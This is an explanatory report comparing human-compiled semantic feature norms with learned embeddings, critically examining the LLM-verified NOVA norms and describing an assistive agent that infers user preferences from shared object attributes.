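# Describing objects by human-named attributes instead of learned embeddings

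## What feature norms and learned embeddings are

Semantic feature norms are tables of everyday objects and their properties, compiled from what many people write when a researcher asks them to describe a lamp, an apple or a dog. A learned embedding describes an object as a list of numbers produced by training a neural network, and nobody chooses what any single number stands for. A program can use either to work out that a lamp is more similar to a chandelier than to a book. Most current AI systems rely on embeddings, but a smaller body of work starts from the human descriptions because a person can read them.

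*Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (Fu and Sridharan, 2026) describes a program in a simulated home that has to decide which object a person means by a vague order, such as "place a fruit on the table" in a kitchen with apples, oranges and bananas. Suppose the user eats an orange most afternoons and asks for a snack when the oranges have run out. The agent should offer an apple before chips. To do that, it needs some record of what oranges and apples have in common.

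### Objects, attributes and norms

An object here is a kind of thing, such as "lamp", rather than a particular lamp. An attribute is one property put into words, such as "emits light". Psychologists who compile norms call it a feature. An attribute need not be essential to its object. In *Salient semantics*, the philosopher Kevin Reuter (2024) points out that a shark is necessarily a fish and typically a predator, and that "attacks humans" stands out in people's idea of a shark even though it is true of hardly any sharks. All three count as attributes. People also leave out many true attributes when they describe an object. For example, hardly anyone would list "has a kidney" for humans, because it doesn't distinguish them from other animals.

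With enough such answers, a researcher can build a table. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which each object gets a row, each attribute gets a column, and each entry records whether people regularly judge the object to have that attribute. Each row is then a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Lions and tigers share many attributes and differ on few, so their vectors are close together.

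### Four objects, described twice

Here is a very small table of this kind, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| | emits light | contains lightbulbs | can be lit for light | has printing on it | has printed text on the pages | can be carried in one hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| chandelier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| book | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| newspaper | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

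Fu and Sridharan give the three attributes about light to the lamp and the chandelier, and the other three to the book and the newspaper. The remaining 1 marks the lamp as something a person can carry in one hand, which is true if it is a small desk lamp.

The most common way to compare two such rows is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

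The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two rows. The bottom is the product of the two rows' lengths, where a row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. When every entry is zero or one, the dot product is the number of attributes the two objects share, and a row's length is the square root of the number of attributes its object has.

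The lamp has four attributes, so its row has length 2. The chandelier has three, so its row has length √3, about 1.732. They share three attributes, which gives a similarity of 3 / (2 × 1.732) = 0.87. The book also has three attributes but shares only one with the lamp, which gives 1 / (2 × 1.732) = 0.29. The book and the newspaper have identical rows, so their similarity is 1. Telling them apart would require another column, such as "appears daily".

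Now the other kind of description. An embedding, as *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) defines it, comes from a learned mapping that turns separate items into dense vectors of real numbers. A language model places a word according to the words around it; a recommender system places a product according to how its users consume it. "Dense" means that most entries differ from zero. The same four objects might look like this:

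| | entry 1 | entry 2 | entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 1.821 | 0.821 | 0.089 |
| chandelier | 1.155 | 1.155 | −0.577 |
| book | 0.195 | 0.609 | 1.609 |
| newspaper | 0.195 | 0.609 | 1.609 |

These numbers come from compressing the first table's six columns into three and rotating the result. No network produced them, and a real embedding usually has hundreds of entries. The compression loses no information here because the three attributes about light always occur together, as do the two about print. The cosines are still 0.87 for lamp and chandelier and 0.29 for lamp and book, so the two tables are equally good for comparing these four objects. But the lamp's 0.821 has no meaning on its own.

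### What "opaque" means

Anyone who has a deep network can print the numbers in its embeddings, but the individual entries don't come with statements that a person could check against the object. Fu and Sridharan call deep networks opaque "black box" systems, which can mislead because the numbers themselves are not hidden.

Training does not require each coordinate of a learned embedding to have a meaning that people can state. It rewards a network for its output, and many different sets of coordinates produce the same output. *Word Embeddings* (2020), a study of how stable these vectors are, shows that rotating a whole space of word vectors leaves every cosine similarity unchanged. Training also starts from random numbers, so each run on the same text orients the space differently. The second coordinate in one run therefore has no particular relation to the second coordinate in the next.

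Changes other than rotation can also leave a network's output the same. Suppose one layer holds a vector h, which the next layer multiplies by a weight matrix W. If D is any invertible matrix (one whose effect another matrix can undo), replacing h by Dh and W by WD⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because WD⁻¹Dh = Wh. But D can stretch the space as well as rotate it, and stretching changes angles. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested this on two small trained networks. In one that classifies handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same while the cosine similarities between internal vectors changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each item's ten nearest neighbours before and after, dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. The average was 0.72, which means that one or two of the ten neighbours were replaced.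 In a network for small photographs, the cosines changed by only 0.05, but the neighbours changed about as much. Cain chose the distortion, so these figures show that similarity scores can change, but not how far off the scores in everyday use are.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* finds that cosine similarities of learned embeddings can be arbitrary for a related reason. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from training objectives that leave the angles unconstrained, and that it disappears when every embedding must have length one. The reply seems right about the cosine score, but the length requirement still leaves the individual entries arbitrary, because a rotation mixes the columns without changing any vector's length.

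Stretching can also distort similarities in an attribute table. Multiplying the column "can be carried in one hand" by three raises the lamp's similarity to the book to 0.78 and lowers its similarity to the chandelier to 0.50, so the lamp is now closer to the book. But in a table, anyone can see which column caused the change and object that portability should not weigh so much.

### Readable and accurate similarity

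Researchers call a similarity measure accurate when it agrees with people's judgments, whether or not it explains them. Suresh and colleagues showed 31 participants a target object and two options, and asked which option was more similar to the target. The majority's choice matched the prediction from the researchers' feature norms, named NOVA, in 86.2% of cases, and the prediction from FastText, a word embedding, in 60.4%. This gap is weak evidence about today's embeddings, because FastText is an old method and the researchers chose the cases to distinguish NOVA from a table made by humans alone.

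A similarity score based on named attributes can be explained, because each part of it has a name. The 0.87 between lamp and chandelier is the sum of three equal parts of 0.29, one each for emitting light, containing lightbulbs and being something one can light. In the dense table, the same 0.87 is 0.61 plus 0.27 minus 0.01, and nobody can check whether the 0.61 is justified because the dimensions are unnamed. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, describe the same difficulty for whole texts. A high score may reflect shared meaning, looser relatedness, relevance to a query, or simply the same words, and readers cannot tell which from the number alone. One method they survey splits the score into parts. It rates "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" at 0.76 overall, and shows that the shared ideas raise the score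 while the different quantities lower it.

As with attribute tables, the similarity between two learned embeddings can be broken down into interpretable parts. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) apply independent component analysis, a statistical method for finding a better set of axes, to learned embeddings. The new axes are easier to interpret, and the cosine becomes a sum of similarities, one per axis.

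Readable vectors have drawbacks too. If a lamp and a watch dial both get a 1 for "emits light", their vectors don't show that the lamp is brighter. *LDIR* (2025), a paper on readable text embeddings, argues more generally that allowing only 0 or 1 greatly limits what a vector can express. Opitz and colleagues report that text embeddings built from yes-or-no questions do not yet seem to fully match ordinary ones, probably because it is hard to find a set of questions that works everywhere.

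### Where the attribute idea comes from

The method goes back to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch at Berkeley. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) had 400 students list attributes of everyday objects, with a minute and a half for each object. There were 120 objects in six categories, including lamp under furniture. Almost no attribute held for all twenty members of a category. The members that people considered most typical shared the most attributes with the others. A year later, in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued that certain attributes tend to occur together, as feathers do with wings, and that one level of naming captures these groupings best. After judges had corrected the students' lists, furniture as a whole had no common attributes. Chair, table and lamp had seven on average, and narrower kinds such as desk lamp added less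 than one more, which is a good reason for norms to describe lamps rather than furniture. Rosch and Mervis also doubted the method, because the setting in which an attribute occurs may always affect how people understand it, so separate attributes "may be an analytic myth". According to Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, researchers in the following decades usually postulated the features themselves, until large norming studies in the 2000s asked hundreds of people to list them.

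Amos Tversky supplied a theory of similarity to go with the lists. Most psychologists then treated objects as points in a space and dissimilarity as the distance between them. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, objected that distance is the same in both directions while human judgment is not: people find North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. In Tversky's contrast model each object is a set of attributes, and the similarity of a to b is

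S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A ∩ B contains the attributes that both objects have, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of attributes is, and θ, α and β are weights. If f counts the attributes in a set, and θ = 1, α = 1 and β = 0.5, the similarity of lamp to chandelier is 3 − 1 − 0 = 2, and that of chandelier to lamp is 3 − 0 − 0.5 = 2.5. This fits ordinary speech, where a chandelier is a sort of lamp. Cosine similarity is 0.87 in both directions, whichever of the two tables is used.

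*On the similarity of features* raises an objection to Tversky that also applies to feature norms. It argues that people identify features by judging similarity, so nobody can define the features in advance and independently of context. Someone who writes "emits light" for both a candle and a lamp has already decided that a flame and a bulb do the same thing. The "emits light" column is still readable, but it depends on a judgment that the table does not record.

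### Three meanings of "concept", and three positions

The word "concept" has several meanings in this literature. Psychologists who compile norms use it for the kind of thing that people describe, as when NOVA is said to cover 786 concepts. This report calls these objects. Fu and Sridharan use it for a set of attributes that tend to occur together, such as emitting light, containing lightbulbs and being something one can light. This report calls such a set a compound concept. Researchers who build "concept-based" networks use it for a single named property that the network predicts, which this report calls an attribute.

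Researchers who want a machine to work with named attributes take one of three approaches. Some, including Fu and Sridharan, describe every object using attributes from human norms and have the program combine these into compound concepts. Others keep the learned embedding because they think it already contains the attributes and that a suitable method can extract them. A third group trains a network to predict named attributes first and then base its decision on those predictions.

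## How people's descriptions become a table of attributes

To compile semantic feature norms, researchers choose a set of objects, ask people to describe them, merge the answers that mean the same thing, and decide how many people must give an answer before it counts. Some researchers then add feature verification, in which they ask whether each attribute is also true of the objects for which nobody listed it. NOVA, the table that Fu and Sridharan use, differs from older norms mainly in that language models did nearly all of the verification.

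The McRae norms have been the usual reference for about twenty years. For these norms, about 725 people described 541 living and nonliving objects, such as dog and chair. *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (Devereux, Tyler and colleagues, 2013) followed much the same procedure for 638 objects and explains it in enough detail to trace a single object through it.

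### Choosing the objects and collecting the lists

The choice of objects matters because an attribute can look distinctive when the other objects that have it are left out. Dandelion was the only flower in the McRae norms, so "is a flower" appeared to be true only of dandelions. Devereux and colleagues kept 490 of the McRae objects, dropped some that Britons don't know well, such as the chickadee and the caribou, and added the buttercup, daisy, sunflower and pansy. They also avoided ambiguous words or explained them, as in "seal (animal)".

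The 123 participants worked at home, in sessions of about an hour that covered thirty objects each. For each attribute, they picked a relation from a menu ("is", "has", "does", "made of", or an open option) and typed the rest. They were asked to give at least five attributes per object, and thirty people described each object.

Kremer and Baroni (2010), in *A Set of Semantic Norms for German and Italian*, asked high-school students to describe each object to imaginary aliens who knew every word of the language except the one for that object. Students had a minute per object and produced about five phrases for each.

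### Merging the wordings

Thirty people describing the same object rarely use the same words, so Devereux and colleagues wrote software that deleted words such as "really" and "very", reduced the remaining words to their stems, and split answers that contained more than one piece of information. "Has a long neck" became two attributes, "has a long neck" and "has a neck". The researchers then corrected the result by hand. For the turtle, they removed "does lay", an extra attribute that the splitting rule had created from "lays eggs".

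Synonyms are harder to identify, so Devereux and colleagues checked whether the same people had used both phrases for an object. Different participants wrote "made of cloth", "made of material" and "made of fabric", which suggests that they had the same attribute in mind and chose different words for it. If many people had written two of these phrases for the same object, they would probably have meant different things by them. To find synonyms across objects, the researchers compressed the table of counts to 50 dimensions and looked for attributes that ended up close together, such as "is absorbent" and "does absorb". They therefore used something very like an embedding to help choose the columns, even though the attributes were named by people.

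Deciding whether two descriptions express the same attribute sometimes takes judgment. The McRae norms list "carnivore" as a category and "eats meat" as a behaviour. Kremer and Baroni thought the two conveyed the same information and merged them. But they kept some German and Italian expressions for webbed feet separate, because the German word refers only to the skin between the toes.

These decisions change the similarity scores. In the previous section's small table, lamp and chandelier share three attributes and have a cosine of 0.87. If people had written "emits light" for the lamp and "gives off light" for the chandelier, and nobody had merged the two phrases, the objects would share only two attributes and the cosine would fall to 0.58.

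### The cutoff

The production frequency of an attribute is the number of people who listed it for an object. The McRae norms include an attribute only if at least five of thirty people gave it. Devereux and colleagues publish everything that at least two people gave, so that users can set their own cutoff. Here are some of their counts for the turtle, taken before the final corrections by hand:

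| Attribute of a turtle | People who listed it (of 30) | Cutoff of five | Cutoff of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| has a shell | 23 | kept | kept |
| swims | 18 | kept | kept |
| lays eggs | 9 | kept | kept |
| is green | 8 | kept | kept |
| has four legs | 5 | kept | kept |
| has a tail | 4 | dropped | kept |
| has a beak | 3 | dropped | kept |
| has a head | 2 | dropped | kept |
| is cold-blooded | 1 | dropped | dropped |
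| returns | 1 | dropped | dropped |

A cutoff is meant to remove one person's odd ideas, and both cutoffs remove "returns", which is hard to interpret. But both also remove "is cold-blooded", and a cutoff of five drops the tail and the head from the turtle's attributes. The two mentions of a head seem to be a by-product of the splitting rule, since the same two participants had written "small head".

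After the cutoff, a researcher can keep the counts as the table's entries or replace them with ones and zeros. Devereux and colleagues keep the counts when they compare objects, so the shell, with 23 mentions, has almost three times the weight of the colour green.

The object list and the merging also affect how much the rows overlap. Devereux and colleagues compared 415 objects that appear in both their CSLB norms and the McRae norms, using a cutoff of five for both. The average object has 14.4 attributes in the CSLB norms and 12.2 in the McRae norms. Attributes that hold for three or more objects account for the difference, with 11.0 per object in the CSLB norms and 8.2 in the McRae norms, as expected from adding related objects and merging more synonyms.

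### Why an empty cell can be wrong

A zero in such a table means that too few people mentioned the attribute, so it is poor evidence that the object lacks it. People leave out attributes that don't set an object apart, such as a human having kidneys, and attributes that are hard to put into words. Kremer and Baroni note that it is easier to write that people use a door than to describe where the handle is and how big it is.

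Feature verification deals with this problem by asking people directly whether an object has a given attribute. Suresh and colleagues note that most people list "has a long neck" for giraffes and swans but little else. When asked, most also agree that a duck, a beer bottle and a cello have long necks.

Verifying a full table takes many questions because people must judge every object on every attribute. Earlier projects therefore verified small tables, or asked only about attributes within one domain, such as animals. NOVA has about 6.4 million cells. At the rate Suresh and colleagues paid, $1.40 for roughly 110 judgments, five judgments per cell would cost about $410,000.

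### How Suresh and colleagues built NOVA

The list of objects starts with the 565 in Ecoset, a collection of frequent and unambiguous object names. It adds objects from the McRae norms and a Dutch-language set, some broad categories such as "animal" and "vehicle", and some narrower kinds such as "robin" and "trout", for a total of 786.

Fifty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then listed attributes. Each person saw at most 75 objects, for a total of at most 3,750 lists. That is fewer than five lists per object on average, compared with thirty in the McRae and CSLB norms. With so few lists, a cutoff of five mentions would have emptied the table, and Suresh and colleagues entered a 1 even if only one person mentioned the attribute.

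The lists contained about 25,000 different phrases. To merge them, the researchers obtained an embedding of each phrase from the language model GPT-3, grouped phrases with similar embeddings, and combined only the groups that were very close. "Has a furry outer layer", "is furry" and "feels furry" became one attribute, while "is hairy" remained separate. This left about 20,000 attributes, from which the researchers drew a random sample of about 8,200. (The exact number must be 8,189, because the reported table size of 6,436,554 cells equals 786 × 8,189.) The sampling left out roughly six in ten attributes, and important ones were as likely to be left out as trivial ones.

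At this point the average object had about 20 attributes, and 78% of the attributes each belonged to only one object. Each of these attributes is a column with a single 1, so it cannot make any two objects similar.

To choose a model for the verification, Suresh and colleagues first collected human answers. They paired objects with attributes at random and asked participants whether each attribute applied, such as whether an alligator has legs, wheels or ears. They told participants to accept an attribute that is only sometimes true, such as "brown" for a dog. 556 people judged 10,545 pairs, with at least five judgments on each. The researchers then asked eight language models the same kind of question and required a one-word answer, true or false.

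GPT-4o, from OpenAI, matched people's answers best when the question came with two worked examples. Flan-T5 XXL, an open model from Google, did best among the models the researchers could run themselves, but it answered "true" too often. Asking GPT-4o about all 6.4 million cells would have cost too much, so the researchers first asked Flan-T5 XXL about every cell that contained a zero. Where it answered "true", they asked GPT-4o the same question. They changed a zero to a 1 only if both models answered "true".

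In the finished table, the average object has about 700 attributes, and only 5% of the attributes belong to a single object. Suresh and colleagues conclude that people may know considerably more about everyday objects than earlier norms suggested. The example of the cello's long neck supports this. Part of the increase may also come from attributes that are true of very many things. The few NOVA attributes that Fu and Sridharan show include "can be a work of art", which seems true of almost any household object, and "may have a long shelf life".

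### The similarity test

If the added entries were mostly noise, they should make the table worse at predicting which objects people find similar. The similarity test from the previous section is relevant here, since NOVA matched the majority's choice in 86.2% of cases and FastText in 60.4%. The test used 1,424 triplets. In one, the target was an accordion and the options were a flute and a geyser. The 31 participants, all psychology students, judged every triplet, except for a few trials lost to technical problems.

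To find triplets that would distinguish NOVA from the human-only table, Suresh and colleagues looked for objects whose distances to other objects differed most between the two, and used only triplets for which the tables gave opposite answers. For example, the accordion is closer to the flute in NOVA but closer to the geyser in the human-only table. Because the tables disagreed on every triplet, NOVA agreed with the majority in 86.2% of them and the human-only table in the other 13.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

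The human lists do so poorly here largely because of how the triplets were selected. With about 20 attributes per object, most of them unique, many pairs of objects share nothing and have a cosine of zero. Two objects with 20 attributes each that share one have a cosine of 0.05. One stray phrase is then enough to put the accordion next to the geyser, and the search for large disagreements finds exactly these accidents. On ordinary triplets the human-only table would surely do better. Still, when the two tables disagree strongly, NOVA is usually right, which is good evidence that the added entries contain real information about the objects.

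The comparison with FastText is less informative. The selection did not depend on FastText, but it favoured triplets for which NOVA gives a clear answer, and NOVA probably gets those right most often. More importantly, Suresh and colleagues did not compare NOVA with a recent embedding, although they had already used one from GPT-3 to merge the phrases. They could also have asked GPT-4o directly whether an accordion is more like a flute or a geyser. Without such a comparison, we can't tell whether NOVA beat FastText because named attributes describe objects better than embeddings do, or because GPT-4o and Flan-T5 XXL contain more information about objects than FastText does.

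### How much of NOVA did people validate?

Fu and Sridharan call NOVA a dataset of "human-validated feature norms". This description fits the columns, since every attribute is something a person wrote about some object, but it fits the entries much less well.

People judged 10,545 of the 6,436,554 pairs, or about one in 610. As Suresh and colleagues describe the procedure, they used these judgments to choose the models and did not put them in the table. The only entries that come directly from people are the original lists, about 20 for each object. The finished table has 700 ones per object, so about 97% of them come from the models. "Human-validated" can therefore only mean that the models proved reliable when checked against people's answers, and that depends on how good the check was.

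Suresh and colleagues scored the models only on the 6,122 pairs that participants answered unanimously. This left out the difficult pairs, the 4,423 of 10,545 (42%) on which participants disagreed. The exclusion is sensible, because when people disagree, either answer from a model matches somebody's. But the models still had to fill in cells like these in the full table. If the sample is typical, there are about 2.7 million of them, five times the number of 1s that the models added.

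Some of the 42% of pairs excluded for disagreement must be ones on which people really differ, such as whether an alligator has ears, but others are not debatable. If each of five people pressed the wrong key 10% of the time, 41% of pairs would show some disagreement even if every answer were obvious. Pairs excluded only because of such mistakes are no harder than the others, so the models' scores would carry over to them. The published scores don't cover the pairs on which people really differ.

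People and models also answered slightly different questions. Participants were told to count attributes that are sometimes true and to go by common opinion on matters such as whether dogs are cute. The models' general prompt included neither instruction.

### What a d′ of 3 means for false entries

Suresh and colleagues summarise the models' accuracy with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory. It combines two rates. The hit rate H is the share of true pairs that the models mark as true. The false-alarm rate F is the share of false pairs that they also mark as true. Then

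d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A model that guesses has equal rates and a d′ of 0. The combination of Flan-T5 XXL and GPT-4o reached a d′ above 3, which is high.

Many combinations of hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) give the same d′, because models that distinguish true from false equally well can differ in how readily they label a pair "true". The response criterion, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], measures this tendency. At c = 0, the model rejects true pairs at the same rate as it accepts false ones. A positive c means it rejects true pairs at a higher rate than it accepts false ones. With d′ = 3 and c = 0, the hit rate is 93.3% and the false-alarm rate is 6.7%.

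The models accept about 93% of true object-attribute pairs and 7% of false ones, but because most attributes are false of most objects, many of the accepted pairs can still be wrong. If only 50 of 1,000 pairs are true, the models accept 47 of them and 63 of the 950 false ones, so more than half of the accepted pairs are wrong. If 500 were true, the same models would accept 467 of them and 33 false ones, and only 7% of the accepted pairs would be wrong.

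NOVA is closer to the second case. Each object has about 8,170 attributes that nobody listed for it, and the models seem to have added about 680 of them. The number of false entries among these 680 depends on the criterion. Assuming that d′ is exactly 3 and that the error rates for the unanimous pairs hold for the whole table, the arithmetic comes out as follows:

| Criterion c | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | False entries per object | Share of added entries that are false | True attributes still missing per object |
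|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | 6.7% | 93.3% | 536 | 79% | 10 |
| 0.55 | 2.0% | 82.8% | 151 | 22% | 110 |
| 0.83 | 1.0% | 75.0% | 74 | 11% | 202 |

With a neutral criterion (c = 0), four in five of the added entries would be false, and 57% would still be false at a somewhat higher d′ of 3.3. With a strict criterion, only about one in ten would be false, but the table would lack some 200 true attributes for each object.

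The stricter rows are more plausible, because a cell became a 1 only if two models agreed, and requiring agreement lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. But Suresh and colleagues report d′ without those rates, and they don't say how many of the 6,122 unanimous pairs were true. So their remark that the models are "quite good at discriminating true positives from true negatives" can be correct even if a large part of the table is wrong.

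The similarity test can't settle this either, because errors shared by similar objects can leave the similarity scores unchanged or even improve them. Suppose the models wrongly labeled both accordions and flutes as having strings. The false entries would bring the two instruments closer together, and people also judge them to be similar. Such errors do more harm to a program that uses the attribute itself, such as one that searches for objects with strings.

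A direct check would take little work because the data already exist. If the 10,545 judged pairs are a random sample, about 900 of them should have a 1 in the finished table. The share of those 900 that people also called true would show how reliable a 1 in NOVA is, without the assumptions about the criterion.

### The missing rejections

There is also a problem with the published counts, which imply that GPT-4o rejected almost none of the pairs it checked. Suresh and colleagues report that Flan-T5 XXL answered "true" for 534,010 pairs and that GPT-4o then rechecked these. That is 679 pairs for each of the 786 objects, or 699 with the 20 or so attributes that people had listed. The finished table has "about 700" attributes per object. Even if "about 700" means as few as 650, GPT-4o rejected at most 7% of the pairs.

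This doesn't fit the rest of the paper. Flan-T5 XXL's weakness was that it answered "true" too often, and the recheck raised its d′. A recheck can only change a "true" to a "false", so it must have rejected something to raise the score.

The version that Suresh and colleagues published in the April 2026 issue of *Topics in Cognitive Science* repeats both figures from the 2025 conference paper and doesn't report the number of rejections. Perhaps 534,010 is the number of pairs that survived the recheck, and the text describes it wrongly. The figures would then be consistent, and Flan-T5 XXL's original number of "true" answers would have been larger. Or the average of 700 may describe the table before the recheck, in which case the finished table has fewer attributes per object than the paper states. GPT-4o may also have agreed with almost everything. The recheck would then have added little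 protection against false entries, and the less favourable rows of the table above would be more likely. The first explanation seems the most natural, but the published numbers can't confirm it.

For their assistant, Fu and Sridharan discard every attribute that holds for only one object in the simulated home, since such an attribute can't be used to apply a preference about one object to another. Applied to all 786 objects, this rule would remove 78% of the attributes in the human-only table and 5% of those in NOVA. So most of the attributes available for building compound concepts are shared between objects only because Flan-T5 XXL and GPT-4o answered "true".

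## The case for building concepts from named attributes

The case for named attributes starts from a shortage of data, because an assistant in a home has to learn each user's habits from few examples. In the household that Fu and Sridharan simulated, the agent had between 138 and 150 recorded interactions with each user, and some of the objects the user asked for next had never come up before.

### Applying evidence about oranges to apples

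Suppose a program stores a user's history as a list of object names. The user has asked for a snack twelve times and taken an orange five times, a banana three times and a packet of chips four times. The user has never taken an apple or a candle, so the history gives the program no reason to offer one before the other. If the program also stores each object's attributes, it can find that eight of the twelve snacks were sweet fruit, which is a reason to offer the apple first.

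Fu and Sridharan present this as a case of a general principle that the designer's choice of representation determines in advance what a system can do. They trace the principle to the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes. Some earlier assistants record how a person has referred to each object, and others store the person's stated preferences. These records help only with the objects they mention.

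The argument works well against programs that store only names. It is weaker against learned embeddings, which also place oranges near apples, so a program could use that closeness to offer the apple. But closeness alone doesn't show how the two fruits are alike. A user who eats oranges and melons may like juicy fruit, while one who eats oranges and bananas may like fruit that is easy to peel. They would want different substitutes, but the distance between orange and apple is the same for both. With a list of attributes, the program can find which ones recur in each user's history.

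The principle also applies to the attributes. NOVA describes kinds of objects rather than individual ones, so two mugs in the same kitchen have identical rows. The agent cannot use those rows to learn that the user prefers the blue mug.

The idea of building new descriptions from familiar parts is old, and cognitive scientists call it compositionality. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle. A person might describe the vehicle as two wheels joined by a platform, with a post on the platform and handlebars on the post, all parts familiar from scooters and motorcycles. This description includes relations between the parts, which Lake and colleagues consider necessary for the full range of human thought. Fu and Sridharan's compound concepts leave out these relations, so "has wheels", "has a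 platform" and "has handlebars" would also be true of a pile of spare parts. The omission probably matters little for guessing which snack somebody wants.

### Why simple rules might suit small data

The other part of the case concerns the number of quantities that a method has to estimate. Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a prediction into parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

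Bias is the error that would remain on average if the method learned from many different samples of data. Variance measures how much its predictions change from one sample to the next. In the snack example, estimating each fruit separately gives high variance, because one more banana and one fewer orange would noticeably change both estimates, while the estimate for fruit as a whole would stay at eight out of twelve. Using that overall estimate for each fruit adds some bias, since a user who loves oranges may dislike apples.

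Fu and Sridharan argue that deep networks, with their many adjustable parameters, tend to have low bias and high variance, and therefore make large errors in new situations. They prefer rules like those studied by Herbert Simon and Gerd Gigerenzer, who held that people often decide well by ignoring part of the information. The agent computes its scores with one such rule, weighted tallying, which adds up the cues in favour of each option and gives more weight to the better cues.

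Lake and colleagues made a similar point about the networks of 2016, which needed hundreds or thousands of pictures of a hairbrush to learn what one looks like. The point is harder to apply to GPT-5.1, the language model that Fu and Sridharan use for comparison. GPT-5.1 reads the user's 150 interactions as text and doesn't adjust its parameters to them, so it can't overfit them in the usual sense. Large networks also often predict well on new data despite having more parameters than training examples, which the simple version of the argument doesn't explain. A language model may still make poor use of a short history, but that has to be tested.

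### The three layers

Fu and Sridharan describe the objects in the simulated home at three levels:

| Layer | What it contains | Example | Same for every user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 3,983 attributes from NOVA, each shared by at least two of the 66 objects | emits light | yes |
| Compound concepts | 2,508 sets of two to five attributes | emits light, contains lightbulbs, can be lit for light | yes |
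| Workflow patterns | pairs of compound concepts | printed reading matter, then a light | no |

Single attributes are not selective enough, so compound concepts combine several of them. "Can be carried in one hand" is true of books and newspapers, but also of many things that nobody reads. A set such as "has printing on it", "has printed text on the pages" and "has a cover" comes closer to describing things meant for reading. People worded the attributes but did not have to decide which combinations matter, because the program finds those by counting.

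The program builds the first two layers before it interacts with any user and keeps them fixed during the tests. Fu and Sridharan plan to let the agent revise these layers in later work.

### Finding the compound concepts

To decide which attributes belong together, the program uses lift, a measure from the study of shopping baskets. Fu and Sridharan take it from Brin, Motwani and colleagues (1997), in *Dynamic itemset counting and implication rules for market basket data*. Where a shop would ask which products people buy together, the program asks which attributes occur in the same objects:

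lift(a, b) = P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))

P(a) is the share of the 66 objects that have attribute a, and P(a, b) is the share that have both. If the two attributes were unrelated, the lift would be about 1.

Suppose that, out of 66 objects, 10 have one attribute and 12 have another. If the attributes were unrelated, we would expect 10 × 12 / 66 = 1.8 objects to have both. If 8 objects have both, the lift is 8 / 1.8 = 4.4, which means the attributes occur together 4.4 times as often as expected.

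The program keeps a pair of attributes if its lift is at least 2.0 and at least 10% of the objects have both attributes. With 66 objects, that means at least seven. The pair in the example meets both conditions.

The program then tries to extend each pair by a third attribute c, using a conditional form of lift:

lift(c | {a, b}) = P(a, b, c) / (P(a, b) × P(c))

The program now treats the pair as a single attribute. Suppose nine objects have c, and seven of these are among the eight that have both a and b. The conditional lift is 66 × 7 / (8 × 9) = 6.4, and seven objects have all three attributes, so the program also keeps the larger set. It continues until no further attribute passes or the set has five members, a limit Fu and Sridharan chose to save computation.

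A compound concept is a set of attributes, and it applies to any object that has all of them. Each of the 2,508 compound concepts applies to at least seven of the 66 objects, so the average object has at least 2,508 × 7 / 66 = 266 compound concepts. A preference about one object can therefore carry over to another through many shared concepts.

### Scoring an object from one user's history

When a command is ambiguous, the agent scores each object that the user might mean. One part of the score, the concept score, measures how well an object x fits the user's earlier choices for the same action:

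S_concept(x) = Σ (records of this action that involve c) / (all records of this action)

The sum runs over every compound concept c that x has. In an example from Fu and Sridharan, the user says "Please put that fruit on the table", and the agent must choose between a banana and an apple. The history contains 98 earlier "put" commands. Of these, 31 involved a compound concept about having a soft interior, which adds 31 / 98 = 0.32 to the banana's score. Another 24 involved one about an elongated shape, which adds 0.24, and the banana's remaining compound concepts add 0.19. The apple gets 0.08 for being crisp and crunchy, a compound concept involved in 8 of the 98 commands. After the program scales the two totals to add up to 1, the banana has 0.78 and the apple 0.22.

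The concept score helps less with an action such as "switch on", which a user may apply to lamps, microwaves and televisions alike. For such cases the program also uses the previous command. It collects the compound concepts of every object that command changed (the trigger) and those of the object the user asked for next (the target). Suppose a user has the agent put a book on the table and then switch on a lamp, and on another day has it fetch the newspaper and then switch on the chandelier. None of the objects repeat, but both times a compound concept for printed matter comes before one for lights. This pair becomes a workflow pattern if it occurs in at least two records and has a lift of at least 1.2. Fu and Sridharan lowered the lift threshold from 2.0 because a single user provides so little data.

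The pattern score of an object x adds up the evidence from every pattern whose trigger has just occurred and whose target x has:

S_pattern(x) = Σ follow rate × lift(trigger, target)

The follow rate is the fraction of the trigger's occurrences that the target immediately followed. If a book-like trigger has occurred 20 times and a lamp-like target followed 12 times, the follow rate is 0.6. If 15 of the 40 "switch on" records involve a lamp-like target, the lift is 0.6 / (15 / 40) = 1.6, and the pattern adds 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96.

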